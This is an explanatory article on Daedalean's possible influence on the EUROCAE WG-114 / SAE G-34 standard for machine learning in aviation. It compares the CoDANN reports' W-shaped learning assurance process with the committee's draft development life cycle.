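# Daedalean's role in the EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34 standard for machine learning in aviation

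## Aviation certification and the committee writing a machine-learning standard

EUROCAE WG-114 / SAE G-34 is a joint committee of two standards bodies, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) and SAE International. Since 2019 it has been writing the first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, a single standard numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. Daedalean, an artificial-intelligence company in Zurich, wrote two reports with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, on how neural networks could meet certification requirements. EASA published the first, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020, when the committee was just starting work, and the second, CoDANN II, followed in May 2021.

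The company and the committee were therefore working on the same problem in the same years, which raises the question of how much of the standard comes from Daedalean. A company can shape a standard by joining the committee, by drafting text, or just by publishing work that the drafters read. Each leaves different evidence, and showing that a company did one does not show that it did the others.

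### How regulators certify aircraft software

Aviation safety rules mostly specify outcomes. For instance, a failure that would destroy a large airliner must be extremely improbable. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rule, usually by following industry standards.

Certification work starts with the whole aircraft. ARP4754 (ED-79 in Europe) covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 (ED-135) covers the accompanying safety assessment. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety* (Thomas, 2025) describes the two as the standard certification processes for civil aircraft worldwide. Engineers first list what each function does, how it could fail and how bad the result would be. They then check a proposed design against those hazards, and finally assess the finished system (*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation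 Systems*, 2026).

The severity of the worst failure determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. DAL A applies where failure could be catastrophic and DAL E where it has no safety effect. The level also depends on the type of aircraft. A catastrophic failure requires DAL A in a large passenger aircraft but may require only DAL C in many small general-aviation aircraft, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

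Below the system level, separate standards govern software and electronic hardware. Air traffic systems have their own standards and scales of assurance levels.

| What the standard governs | Aircraft | Air traffic and ground systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | ED-79 / ARP4754, with ED-135 / ARP4761 for safety | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 |
| Software | ED-12C / DO-178C | ED-109A / DO-278A, ED-153 |
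| Electronic hardware | ED-80 / DO-254 | ED-80 / DO-254 |

The most relevant standard here is DO-178C, under which developers turn the system's requirements into software requirements and refine these until a programmer can write code from them. They must link every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a requirement that justifies it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At design assurance level (DAL) C, the tests must reach every statement, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or an unintended function.

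None of these documents is law. A standard takes practical effect when a regulator recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a way to show that a product meets a safety rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this for DO-178C in advisory circular AC 20-115D. A manufacturer may propose another method, but it must then convince the regulator to accept the method as well as the product.

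Regulators can recognize a new EUROCAE standard quickly. EUROCAE published ED-321, on endurance testing of electric and hybrid engines, in early 2024, and reports that EASA proposed it as a means of compliance that December. The committee wants the same status for ED-324 / ARP6983, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, treats that recognition as the expected outcome. A regulator would still have to accept the final text, which is not finished yet.

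### Why trained weights break the chain

Suppose a requirement says to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. A programmer writes `if height < 500 and gear_up: warn()`. The 500 in the code comes directly from the requirement. A reviewer can check the line by reading it and test it at 499 and 501 feet, just either side of the limit.

Suppose an engineer trains a model for the same job, using recorded approaches that someone has labelled "warn" or "do not warn". With the gear up, about the simplest possible model computes a score from the height *h*, say −0.021*h* + 10.4, and warns whenever the score is positive. The training procedure, not the engineer, set those two numbers, because they gave few errors on the recordings. With only two numbers, the engineer can still work out where the warnings start. The score crosses zero at 10.4 / 0.021, or about 495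 feet, so the model stays silent between 495 and 500 feet, where the requirement calls for a warning.

A network that finds runways in camera images may have millions of such numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them all together to reduce the error across the whole image set. There is no threshold to solve for, and nobody can identify the weights that implement "find the runway". Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either, because in an ordinary network almost every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. A single test image can exercise nearly all the code but show very little about how the network will handle the next one.

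The requirement also specifies less than it appears to. No engineer can define a runway in pixels, so the training images become part of the specification. Three of the committee's leaders listed how datasets might contribute to the specification as an open problem in their keynote, *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021). In a September 2026 conference paper, the regulator EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as developers do for conventional systems.

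The committee set out these problems in its first publication, the 61-page Statement of Concerns, numbered ER-022 by EUROCAE and AIR6988 by SAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) dates the report to 30 April 2021. The committee assessed whether each of the current software, hardware and system standards was compatible with a typical machine-learning project. EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), the notice announcing the report, calls it a gap analysis and a list of concerns to resolve before anyone can produce a means of compliance.

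In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee boiled the gap down to three assumptions behind the current approach:

- Engineers build from knowledge, which they write down as requirements and models. In machine learning they build from data.
- People design software and hardware in a form that other people can understand and audit. The inner design of a trained model is too complex for anyone to follow directly.
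- Source code traces to functional requirements. Here the machine produces the detailed design, and that design does not trace directly to what the function is for.

The landing-gear example illustrates the third point. The first point is probably more fundamental, because even perfect traceability would be of little use if the top-level requirement were incomplete.

The 2021 keynote covered the same issues in more detail. Under data, Gabreau and colleagues listed bias, completeness and whether a dataset represents real operations. Under robustness, they asked how much a model changes when its training set changes, and how to detect abnormal or hostile inputs. They treated explanation as a separate problem, because a software developer, a pilot, a regulator and an accident investigator each need a different explanation, and because the correlations a model learns don't supply the causes an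 explanation needs.

The committee decided to keep the existing standards. Its document fits between the system level and the software and hardware levels, and applies to an "ML constituent", the draft's term for one or more models plus the data processing they need. Developers treat the constituent as one entity for assurance. ARP4754 still governs the system above the constituent, and DO-178C and DO-254 still apply to ordinary software and hardware. The new standard adds a development life cycle for the model itself, the MLDL.

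### Who sits on the committee

EUROCAE and SAE announced their groups on the same day, 19 June 2019, during the Paris Air Show. EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) gave WG-114 six months to release the Statement of Concerns, but it took 22. Part of the delay may just have been the slow start of a large group, which held its first joint plenary only in March 2020, according to the article *AI in aviation* (2024) by Olivio, the committee's vice chair and a researcher at the aircraft maker Embraer.

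By February 2021 the group had more than 500 engineers and researchers. According to Gabreau and colleagues, they included people from aircraft, engine and component makers, drone and air-taxi companies, technology suppliers, operators and airlines. The FAA, EASA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators had also joined, as had public bodies such as NASA and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

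The authorities that will judge the standard are helping to write it. They can object early, but taking part does not commit them to accepting the result. EASA has been in close contact with the committee. In an April 2025 video, EUROCAE (2025) introduced EASA's Françoise Triboulet as a committee member and covered how the draft standard traces to EASA's concept paper on AI.

Fewer people work on the standard at any one time than the figure of 500 suggests. SAE Update (2024) reported that about 40 members attended the committee's 24th plenary in person in December 2023 and more than 100 joined online. They were consolidating draft 5B after years of resolving conflicting views. Public documents rarely show who wrote what, so it is hard to trace any passage to Daedalean or any other company. The August 2025 slides, for example, credit the content to individuals "too many to name" in addition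 to the presenters, leaders and editors.

Two companies have held the chairs on the EUROCAE side, at least at the dates on record. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus and Béatrice Pesquet-Popescu of Thales were co-chairs in 2021, and Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales hold the posts now. The drafting happens in subgroups, which EUROCAE lists as follows:

- SG-1: airborne and ground applications
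- SG-2/3: the machine learning development life cycle
- SG-4: implementation and verification
- SG-5/7: system-level and safety questions
- SG-8: human factors
- SG-9: information security, set up in 2025

The double numbers suggest that the committee began with seven subgroups and merged some of them, adding the last two later.

### The schedule and present status of the standard

In February 2021 the committee's leaders expected to publish the first issue of the standard in 2022 and a second issue, on other AI techniques, in 2024, but neither appeared.

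A taxonomy (ER-027 / AIR6987) appeared on 12 December 2024, classifying AI techniques for aeronautical products in 25 pages. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) makes clear that the taxonomy contains no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. It gives manufacturers and authorities a common vocabulary. EUROCAE (2024) announced it the same day and quoted an SAE director who expected the committee to finish the main document in 2025.

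The main document then went through two rounds of outside comment. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. On 1 August, EUROCAE opened Draft 7 to comment by members and non-members until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that point, SAE and EUROCAE planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. Neither organisation appears to have said publicly whether the second ballot took place.

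The standard, ED-324, was not published by June 2026, or by the third quarter of 2026, the later target given in EUROCAE's annual report. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the group's page, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. At the start of December, the latest items in EUROCAE's news list did not mention its publication. As far as the public record shows, the standard remains unpublished four years after the date its leaders first gave.

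The new date probably means "by the end of the year". The same page lists 31 December 2020 for the Statement of Concerns, which came out in April 2021, and 31 December 2024 for the taxonomy, which came out on 12 December 2024. An earlier version of the page listed 31 December 2025 for ED-324.

The document's title has narrowed, and its ambitions may have too. During the 2025 consultation EUROCAE called it a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The current title refers to development and assurance "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. SAE has also changed the document's prefix from AS, for aerospace standard, to ARP, for recommended practice. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, an article on the committee's life cycle, still refers to it as AS6983.

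As of Draft 7, the first issue covers only models that developers train on labelled examples before release and that do not keep learning in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, up to DAL C or its ground equivalents. It leaves out information security and human factors, on which EUROCAE plans separate reports by the end of 2026. Other reports, on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), worked use cases and how to apply ED-324, have target dates in mid-2027.

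In November 2025, before the standard was final, EASA proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) that refer to the committee's draft. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, is still to come. Even if ED-324 / ARP6983 appears on its current schedule, the European rules it is meant to support may not be ready.

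## What Daedalean contributed, and by which routes

Daedalean's best-documented contribution came through its published work, the two CoDANN reports. EASA has confirmed that it used findings from both in its guidance on machine learning, and EASA staff sit on the committee. The evidence that Daedalean belonged to the committee is indirect, and the public lists of the committee's leaders and drafters include nobody from the company.

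### Membership of the committee

Daedalean was a full member of EUROCAE in 2020–21, according to the member list in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2020 2021*. Full membership gives access to every working group and its documents, and is meant for organisations that want to take part in more than one group. A company interested only in WG-114 could have taken limited membership, which covers a single group. Daedalean had the right to join WG-114 and an obvious reason to do so, but the list doesn't show which groups each member joined. The company would also have been interested in EUROCAE's work on standards for vertical take-off aircraft and for detecting and avoiding other traffic, both close to its business.

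In a report Daedalean wrote for the FAA, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) surveyed current work on machine learning in safety-critical systems. They described the committee's origins, size and objectives in about a page, citing the two organisations' websites and a press release. They did not mention that Daedalean was a member, although the same survey presents the two EASA projects as Daedalean's own. They also called the findings of the Statement of Concerns "compatible" with CoDANN I, which sounds more like a comment on other people's work.

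This silence is only weak evidence, because a technical report for a regulator need not list committee memberships, and engineers often attend standards meetings without their employers advertising it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) says that the first project "happened in parallel" with the committee's work, and refers to a comparative survey in chapter 3 of CoDANN I. That is consistent with Daedalean being outside the committee, but also with its having people on both the project and the committee. Membership seems likely, given the EUROCAE list, but nothing here confirms it.

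### Drafting of the standard

There is less evidence that Daedalean drafted any of the text. The EUROCAE-side chairs on record are all from Airbus and Thales. In 2021 the committee's leaders thanked ten people by name as the core team of subgroup 3, which defined the machine learning development life cycle (MLDL). The ten came from Airbus, Boeing, Dassault Aviation, Embraer, Leonardo, Raytheon, Rockdale Systems, the French aviation university ENAC, and the Technical University of Munich together with the software company MathWorks.

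None of them worked for Daedalean. However, these lists cover only the leaders and most active members of one subgroup at one date, in a very large committee. They would not include an engineer who supplied a paragraph to another subgroup in 2022 or commented on the draft in SAE's first ballot. At most, they show that Daedalean did not lead the drafting of the life cycle, the part of the standard closest to CoDANN.

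### The two projects with EASA

The CoDANN reports came out of Innovation Partnership Contracts, under which a company gets access to EASA's technical expertise and the agency sees a new technology early enough to look for gaps in its rules. The first contract ran from July 2019 to March 2020, starting within weeks of the committee's creation. It produced a 135-page report, and EASA published a 104-page extract. The report's running example was Daedalean's landing guidance system, which uses a camera and neural networks to find a runway and work out the aircraft's position relative to it.

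CoDANN I examined which parts of the existing guidance still work for neural networks and how to fill the gaps. Its main proposal was learning assurance, organised as a W-shaped development process. EASA described the report as "a first major step" in defining learning assurance and said the agency would next generalise the results beyond the single use case.

The second contract started in July 2020. Daedalean's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, said in the helicopter magazine Vertical that the company would take a real in-flight system "through a certification trajectory to find the open questions". This time the system was one that detects other aircraft in camera images. CoDANN II covered what the first project had left out, mainly how to move a trained model onto aircraft hardware without losing its performance guarantees, what explainability should mean, and how to fit a network into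 a full safety assessment.

Six people from EASA and seven from Daedalean wrote CoDANN II, with Xavier Henriquel of EASA and Corentin Perret-Gentil of Daedalean as principal authors. This joint authorship makes it hard to credit particular ideas to the company. Balduzzi and colleagues referred to "Daedalean's W-shaped Learning Assurance process", but learning assurance was also a building block of EASA's AI roadmap, published in February 2020, a month before CoDANN I. The agency and the company were already working together by then, so the idea may have come from either.

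According to EASA's 2024 page for *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the first public version of the report omitted an appendix for confidentiality reasons. The appendix examines whether graphics processors, the usual hardware for running neural networks, can comply with EASA's existing guidance on electronic hardware and multi-core processors. Daedalean made the appendix public in January 2024, so committee members who relied on the public version could not have used it before then.

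### From CoDANN into EASA's guidance

EASA opened its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* for comment in April 2021 and published the final version that December. Level 1 means AI that assists a human. EASA (2021) said it had used "some findings from both CoDANN projects" in the draft. This is direct evidence of influence because it comes from the organisation that was influenced.

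The joint project also took ideas from EASA. Cima and colleagues wrote that EASA's guidance and CoDANN II developed in parallel and benefited from each other, with Daedalean contributing its experience of building such products. For example, CoDANN II adopted the new names that EASA's guidance had given to two steps of the W-shaped process.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, which added Level 2 (humans and AI working as a team), still devotes about 14 pages to Daedalean's landing system as a worked example. It also includes examples from other organisations, including an automatic taxiing system from a similar contract with Boeing. Daedalean was an early partner, but EASA also worked with Collins Aerospace on using mathematical proof methods in learning assurance.

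Some of the trade press overstated the status of EASA's December 2021 guidance. Avionics News (2023) reported that it "describes the W and requires compliance with it", but the guidance is a concept paper, which can't require anything by itself. EASA presents the paper's objectives as an early indication of what it may expect from applicants and says they are not yet definitive guidance. Daedalean's own claim that its reports "partly led to" the guidance is more accurate.

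EASA first proposed the binding rules in November 2025, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. Ryan reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026 EASA published another issue of the concept paper, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, its category for advanced automation. The guidance therefore already goes beyond the kinds of system in the CoDANN reports, while the rules for the simpler levels remain unfinished.

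### From EASA's guidance to the committee

At least two EASA employees connect these documents. Guillaume Soudain co-wrote CoDANN II and is the named author of the concept paper's second issue. Triboulet reviewed that issue and also belongs to the committee. So an idea from CoDANN could have reached the committee through EASA without anyone from Daedalean present.

EASA and the committee also draw on each other's work. EASA expects to complete the means of compliance in its concept paper partly from the committee's progress. If the concept paper and the standard share wording, that won't show which used it first.

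There is direct evidence that the committee's leaders knew of CoDANN I as well. In 2021 they cited "Cluzeau et al., 2015", which is almost certainly CoDANN I with the wrong year, since Jean-Marc Cluzeau was one of the EASA staff on the CoDANN work and the agency only set up its AI task force in October 2018. They cited it first as EASA guidance for the building blocks of trustworthy AI, and then as one of seven published proposals for a machine-learning life cycle. They explained that the committee was writing its own life cycle because none of the seven was fully integrated with aviation's existing standards, and most lacked the detail that certification needs.

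This citation shows that the leaders knew of the report, but not that they copied from it. Another of the seven proposals was a March 2021 white paper from DEEL, a French and Canadian research project whose industrial members include Airbus and Thales, which employ the committee's chairs. Balduzzi and colleagues found the white paper's conclusions compatible with CoDANN too, and noted that it cites CoDANN I. A concept that appears in both CoDANN and the draft standard could therefore have come directly from CoDANN, through EASA, through DEEL, or from engineers who reached the same answer independently. The last possibility is plausible because anyone adapting aviation's existing process to machine learning will need steps for data, training and verification.

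The FAA project, which ran from September 2020 to September 2021, was another possible route. Its stated goals included informing FAA policy and "future industry standard development", and the FAA has people on the committee. But the project's report carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy, and there is no public record of what, if anything, FAA staff took from it into the drafting.

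### Certifying a product without the standard

Daedalean sought certification for traffic detection without waiting for the committee. Its certification roadmap, *Robust & Safe*, dates the application for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing type of aircraft, to December 2021. In April 2022 the FAA issued an "issue paper" and EASA a "certification review item", which regulators use to agree with an applicant on how a novel feature can meet the rules when the standard methods do not fit.

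EASA's concept paper lists certification review items as one way to bring its material into a project. Learning assurance could reach a product this way, through an individual application, years before ED-324 / ARP6983 exists. Applications could also influence the standard, since regulators who have argued through a real case will know which objectives an applicant can meet. Discussions inside a certification project are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know whether this has happened.

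The company planned to certify traffic detection at DAL C in 2023, along with landing guidance as an aid to the pilot. It planned an upgrade to DAL B in 2024 to let the landing system control the aircraft directly in an emergency. A company profile for a May 2025 trade show, SourceHere's *Daedalean*, still described the company as "working to certify" its products. In a June 2025 press release, Daedalean (2025) announced a partnership with the German avionics firm AEE to bring "certifiable" AI to the cockpit, which suggests that the AI was not yet certified. The first products were about two years late at that point, and there appears to have been no public announcement of a certificate since.

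It isn't clear whether the technology, the regulators or a shortage of money caused the delay. The lack of a finished standard may have contributed. Even a standard finished on time would not have covered the whole plan. Draft 7 stops at DAL C, so the emergency landing function would still have needed a special agreement with the regulators.

### Commercial interest and the change of owner

Daedalean had a commercial stake in these rules because its main products depend on neural networks, and it could not sell them for safety-critical use until regulators had some way to approve them. It had partnered with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring these products to market, and Honeywell's venture arm had invested in the company, according to Avionics News (2023). In a white paper, Daedalean (2022) laid out a path from basic pilot assistance to monitored autonomy by 2028.

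Both CoDANN reports used Daedalean's own products as examples, and one of those products later became an example in EASA's guidance. Rules worked out on camera systems with offline training may fit such systems better than other kinds of machine learning, and a company that helped write the concepts starts with an advantage in meeting them. This can happen without bad faith, because people naturally notice the problems their own product has.

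Several things limit the risk. EASA staff co-wrote the reports, the agency opened its guidance to public comment, and its other partners brought different systems. Airbus and Thales also have commercial interests in the standard, and they hold much more formal power over its text. Daedalean's narrower product range was useful too, because the discussion had to cover details that a general paper could skip, such as what happens to guarantees about a model when engineers convert it to run on different hardware. The practical experience was probably worth the conflict of interest, at least while the output was non-binding and other companies could challenge it.

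Daedalean may now have less reason to invest in civil standards than it did in 2020, because its new owner works in defence and military aircraft generally fall outside EASA's certification rules. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean, in a deal worth CHF 180 million (about $225 million). The companies had first announced the deal in August 2025, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* (October 2026) describes Destinus as a European missile and drone developer. Destinus says Daedalean will continue its civil work, including pilot assistance and safety-critical autonomy, while its technology also goes into defence products.

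## The W-shaped process compared with the committee's development life cycle

The CoDANN reports and the committee's draft both set out steps for building and checking a model, and the steps overlap a great deal. They differ most after training, when engineers move the model onto aircraft hardware.

### Learning assurance

Ordinary development assurance gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and code. Learning assurance extends this to a process in which a model learns from data. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in that process. The resulting system must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle both inputs it has never seen (generalization) and small disturbances (robustness).

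EASA has softened the definition slightly. Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* (2023) quotes the 2021 version, which calls for sufficient generalization and robustness "guarantees". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, quotes the 2024 version, which has "capabilities" instead. EASA may have made the change because guarantees about unseen data are hard to obtain.

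### The W-shaped process on a runway network

Aviation's usual V-shaped process runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W-shaped process goes down and up twice. Developers first train a model and test it on the development computers, which brings them to the middle peak of the W. They then convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and test it again.

Balduzzi and colleagues worked through the steps for Daedalean's landing system, which has two neural networks. The first finds runways in a 12-megapixel camera image. The second takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's geometry. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers. They concentrated on the second network.

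The process starts with requirements. Some are ordinary software requirements, such as running the network in under 5 milliseconds, which developers handle under DO-178C. Others define what the network must output: the runway's geometry and an estimate of the network's own uncertainty. The rest define the images it must handle, such as those of runways 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away, within set limits of brightness, contrast and sharpness.

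In data management, the team turns those conditions into datasets. Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled camera images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling the camera images at about 20 seconds each would take about 1,100 hours. The annotators worked separately from the developers, who could inspect a sample and accept or reject a batch but could not correct it. Most of the images went into training. Smaller validation sets, used to compare candidate models, included whole approaches and whole runways that Daedalean had kept out of training. A runway the model has never seen is a much harder test than an image taken a fraction of a second after a training image.

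Learning process management covers the choices developers should make before training: the type of network, the training settings, how to measure errors and how much error is acceptable. If they set the acceptable error after training, they could pick a target that the model already met. Daedalean chose four copies of a network with about 2.25 million weights each, started from different random values, so that disagreement among them could reveal an unfamiliar image. It also checked the uncertainty estimates. About 68% of errors should fall within the standard deviation the network predicts, and a lower share means the network is overconfident.

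Developers then train candidate models and compare them on the validation data until one does well enough. They record every experiment and don't use the test dataset in any of them. The wording of CoDANN I was misleading on this point, and CoDANN II corrected it.

Developers first use the test dataset during learning process verification, in the middle of the W. They run the chosen model on it, look for patterns in the errors and pass them to the safety assessment. Daedalean used a substitute for the FAA project because the system was still in design and a suitable test dataset would have taken considerable time and money to build. The flight tests in Florida don't fully make up for this, since Daedalean had already collected about 20,000 images in the area, including images from 25 approaches to a runway it later used in the demonstrations. This application of the W is therefore unusually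 detailed but lacks the process's main independent check.

Model implementation moves the model to the aircraft. Training usually runs on graphics processors with uncertified software, while the aircraft needs hardware and software that can meet DO-254 and DO-178C. Engineers may have to convert the model to another format, store its weights at lower precision (quantization) or remove some of them (pruning), and any of these changes can alter the model's output.

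Inference model verification therefore repeats the tests with the model on its final hardware ("inference" means running a trained model). Engineers also check timing, memory, and how the network's errors pass through the software that smooths its estimates. If the deployed model passes the repeated tests, developers need less proof that the training software worked correctly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA similarly prefers in its guidance that applicants rely on the training environment as little as possible, and it requires them to show that conversion has not degraded the model.

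The next step is independent data and learning verification, which CoDANN I called "data verification". Reviewers confirm that the test data was not used in training, that the datasets cover the required conditions, and that nobody has overlooked a difference between the trained model and the deployed one. The W-shaped process then rejoins ordinary development at requirements verification, where testers run the whole item, including its conventional software, on normal and abnormal cases.

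### Where the new evidence fits in DO-178C

Balduzzi and colleagues also compared learning assurance with the ten tables of objectives in DO-178C. Four tables needed no additional outputs: the review of high-level requirements, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authorities. Planning includes a new document, the Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant explains how it will meet the learning objectives.

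The bigger changes come where DO-178C depends on the code itself. The applicant would supply an analysis of the network's performance in addition to the source code review, and an analysis of how well the test data cover the operating conditions in addition to the measurement of how much code the tests exercise.

These additions are sensible, but they are a different kind of evidence. A program has a finite number of statements, so testers can reach all of them, whereas nobody can list every scene that contains a runway. The comparison helps show where the new evidence belongs in a certification file, but it doesn't establish that this evidence is as strong as what DO-178C normally provides.

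### The committee's life cycle

The committee's leaders described the MLDL in 2021 as starting from the system requirements assigned to the machine-learning part. Developers refine these into requirements for the data and the model, set up the training environment, and prepare training, validation and test datasets. They also describe the processing that inputs will need in service, which may differ from that of the training data. For the runway network, the in-service processing would include cropping the image and resizing the crop.

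Model design covers most of the work that the W-shaped process splits into learning process management and training. Developers choose an architecture, specify the training, select the settings, train the weights and optimize the result. They then write implementation requirements for the software and hardware engineers. Validation checks that requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks that the datasets and the model meet them. Configuration management runs throughout so that a team can recreate an earlier dataset or model to investigate a problem.

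This version of the MLDL ended with the implementation requirements, the test dataset and the documentation. The leaders placed verification of the deployed model outside it, and software and hardware engineers were to use the test dataset in their own part of the work. Companies could follow any development cycle, including a V, a W, a waterfall or an agile process (short, repeated rounds of development), provided that they met the objectives.

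The draft then changed. By 2023, according to Monzon Diaz, the first step was to define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning function is meant to work. The draft had also adopted the ML constituent as its unit. In their August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE divided constituents into two categories:

- In category 1 the constituent is a container of items. The runway network might run on a dedicated chip while a separate program prepares its crops, and developers would assure the two together.
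- In category 2 the constituent is part of one item. The network and its crop processing might sit inside a larger landing program that also contains conventional code.

Daedalean's scheme in the FAA report is closest to category 2. It puts each network inside a single software or hardware item, next to conventional requirements, and has no obvious equivalent of the container. But it shares the idea that developers should not assure a network in isolation, since an item with only data requirements would be impossible to verify by itself.

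The steps match roughly as follows.

| W-shaped process | MLDL in 2021 | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Design requirements for data and model | Constituent requirements and architecture |
| Data management | Data management | Data management |
| Learning process management | Environment set-up and part of model design | Mostly model design |
| Model training | Model design | Model design |
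| Learning process verification | Verification with the test dataset | Verification |
| Model implementation | Implementation requirements only | Constituent implementation |
| Inference model verification | Outside the MLDL | Constituent verification, after the MLDL |
| Independent data and learning verification | No separate step; dataset verification covers part of it | No separate step; verification covers part of it |
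| Requirements verification | Outside the MLDL | System-level verification under existing standards |

The 2025 draft covers the deployed model in a separate stage after the MLDL. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess the model's fidelity to the trained version after integration, because they cannot confirm it by checking software and hardware items one at a time. This stage brings the draft much closer to the W, although the MLDL itself stops earlier. Comparing only the MLDL with the W therefore overstates the difference.

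### Trying the draft on a drone detector

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) describes how engineers from the French company CS Group and two research institutes applied part of an interim draft to a ground-based camera system that detects intruding drones. They first wrote down the system's operating conditions and then translated these into properties of images, such as brightness, object size and position. One condition was that drones could appear anywhere in the picture.

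Their data did not meet it, because 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on such images could learn to associate drones with the centre and miss one entering from the side. The team surrounded each image with background images and cut out windows at random positions, which spread the objects evenly. This and other changes more than tripled the dataset. The case is good evidence that the draft's data steps can expose a real fault before training, though the paper gives no accuracy figures for before and after the correction.

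Implementation was harder. On an ordinary processor, the generated code stayed close to the description of the network and was easy to trace, but it missed the 50-millisecond limit even after optimization. A graphics processor was far faster, taking about 7% as long on one of the network's layers, but the code depended on a closed library from Nvidia. The team wrote its own replacement for the library's matrix multiplication. It was slower than Nvidia's, but the team reports that it was fast enough.

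It isn't entirely clear how the system meets its time limit for distant drones. The best published time is 15 milliseconds for one image tile, and the distant zone needs eight tiles, which would take about 120 milliseconds if the processor runs them one at a time. Belcaid and colleagues also acknowledge that their traceability ends at Nvidia's drivers.

### Graphics processors

The drone project ran into a problem with graphics processors, which CoDANN II and the draft standard handle differently. CoDANN II devotes Appendix B to the problem. The committee's slides group graphics processors with sensors, memory and data links as supporting hardware, which the draft treats "as random hardware".

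The slides don't define the phrase. In safety assessment, random failures are breakdowns such as a worn-out component, and analysts estimate how often they occur. If that is the meaning here, the phrase excludes design faults in a processor or its driver, which are harder to address and could produce the same wrong answer every time the same image appears. DO-254 still applies to hardware below the constituent, so the draft hasn't exempted graphics processors from design assurance. But it seems to leave these design faults to existing standards, and Appendix B exists because compliance with those standards was in doubt.

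Daedalean had not solved the problem in its own prototype either. The system that flew in Florida used a graphics processor and an experimental Linux program because time was short. Balduzzi and colleagues expected that a certified product would probably use a programmable chip or a custom-designed one.

### Explainability

Chapter 4 of CoDANN II covers explanations for developers and certifiers as well as for pilots. Daedalean tested an explanation method for developers and certifiers on the runway network by blurring parts of the image and measuring how the estimated position changed. Blurring the runway nearly always changed the estimate more than blurring the background, which suggests that the network relied on the runway, as it should. On an approach to Buochs in Switzerland, however, it depended less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer.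 A developer would want to investigate that shift, which ordinary accuracy figures might never have revealed.

The system can show pilots the estimated runway outline over the camera image. If the outline matches the runway, the position estimate is accurate enough, regardless of how the network computed it.

Because the committee's draft leaves human factors to a separate report, it omits most of what concerns pilots and controllers. That report was at an early stage in August 2025. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the subgroup responsible had an approved charter and planned to choose use cases and identify concerns. The exclusion need not affect explanations for engineers, since the 2021 MLDL said that training requirements should help make a model explainable. EASA's later guidance also separates the two, treating explanations for developers as part of AI assurance and explanations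 for users as human factors. The draft covers explainability more narrowly than CoDANN II, but the committee has only postponed the part that concerns pilots.

### Whether the MLDL derives from the W

Monzon Diaz provides the most direct evidence that the MLDL came from the W-shaped process, writing that it is "based on the W-shaped process framework proposed by EASA". He works for Airbus Defence and Space and thanked Christophe Gabreau, a co-chair of the committee in 2021, for reviewing the paper, so his statement deserves some weight. However, he credits EASA and doesn't specify which parts of the MLDL came from the W-shaped process.

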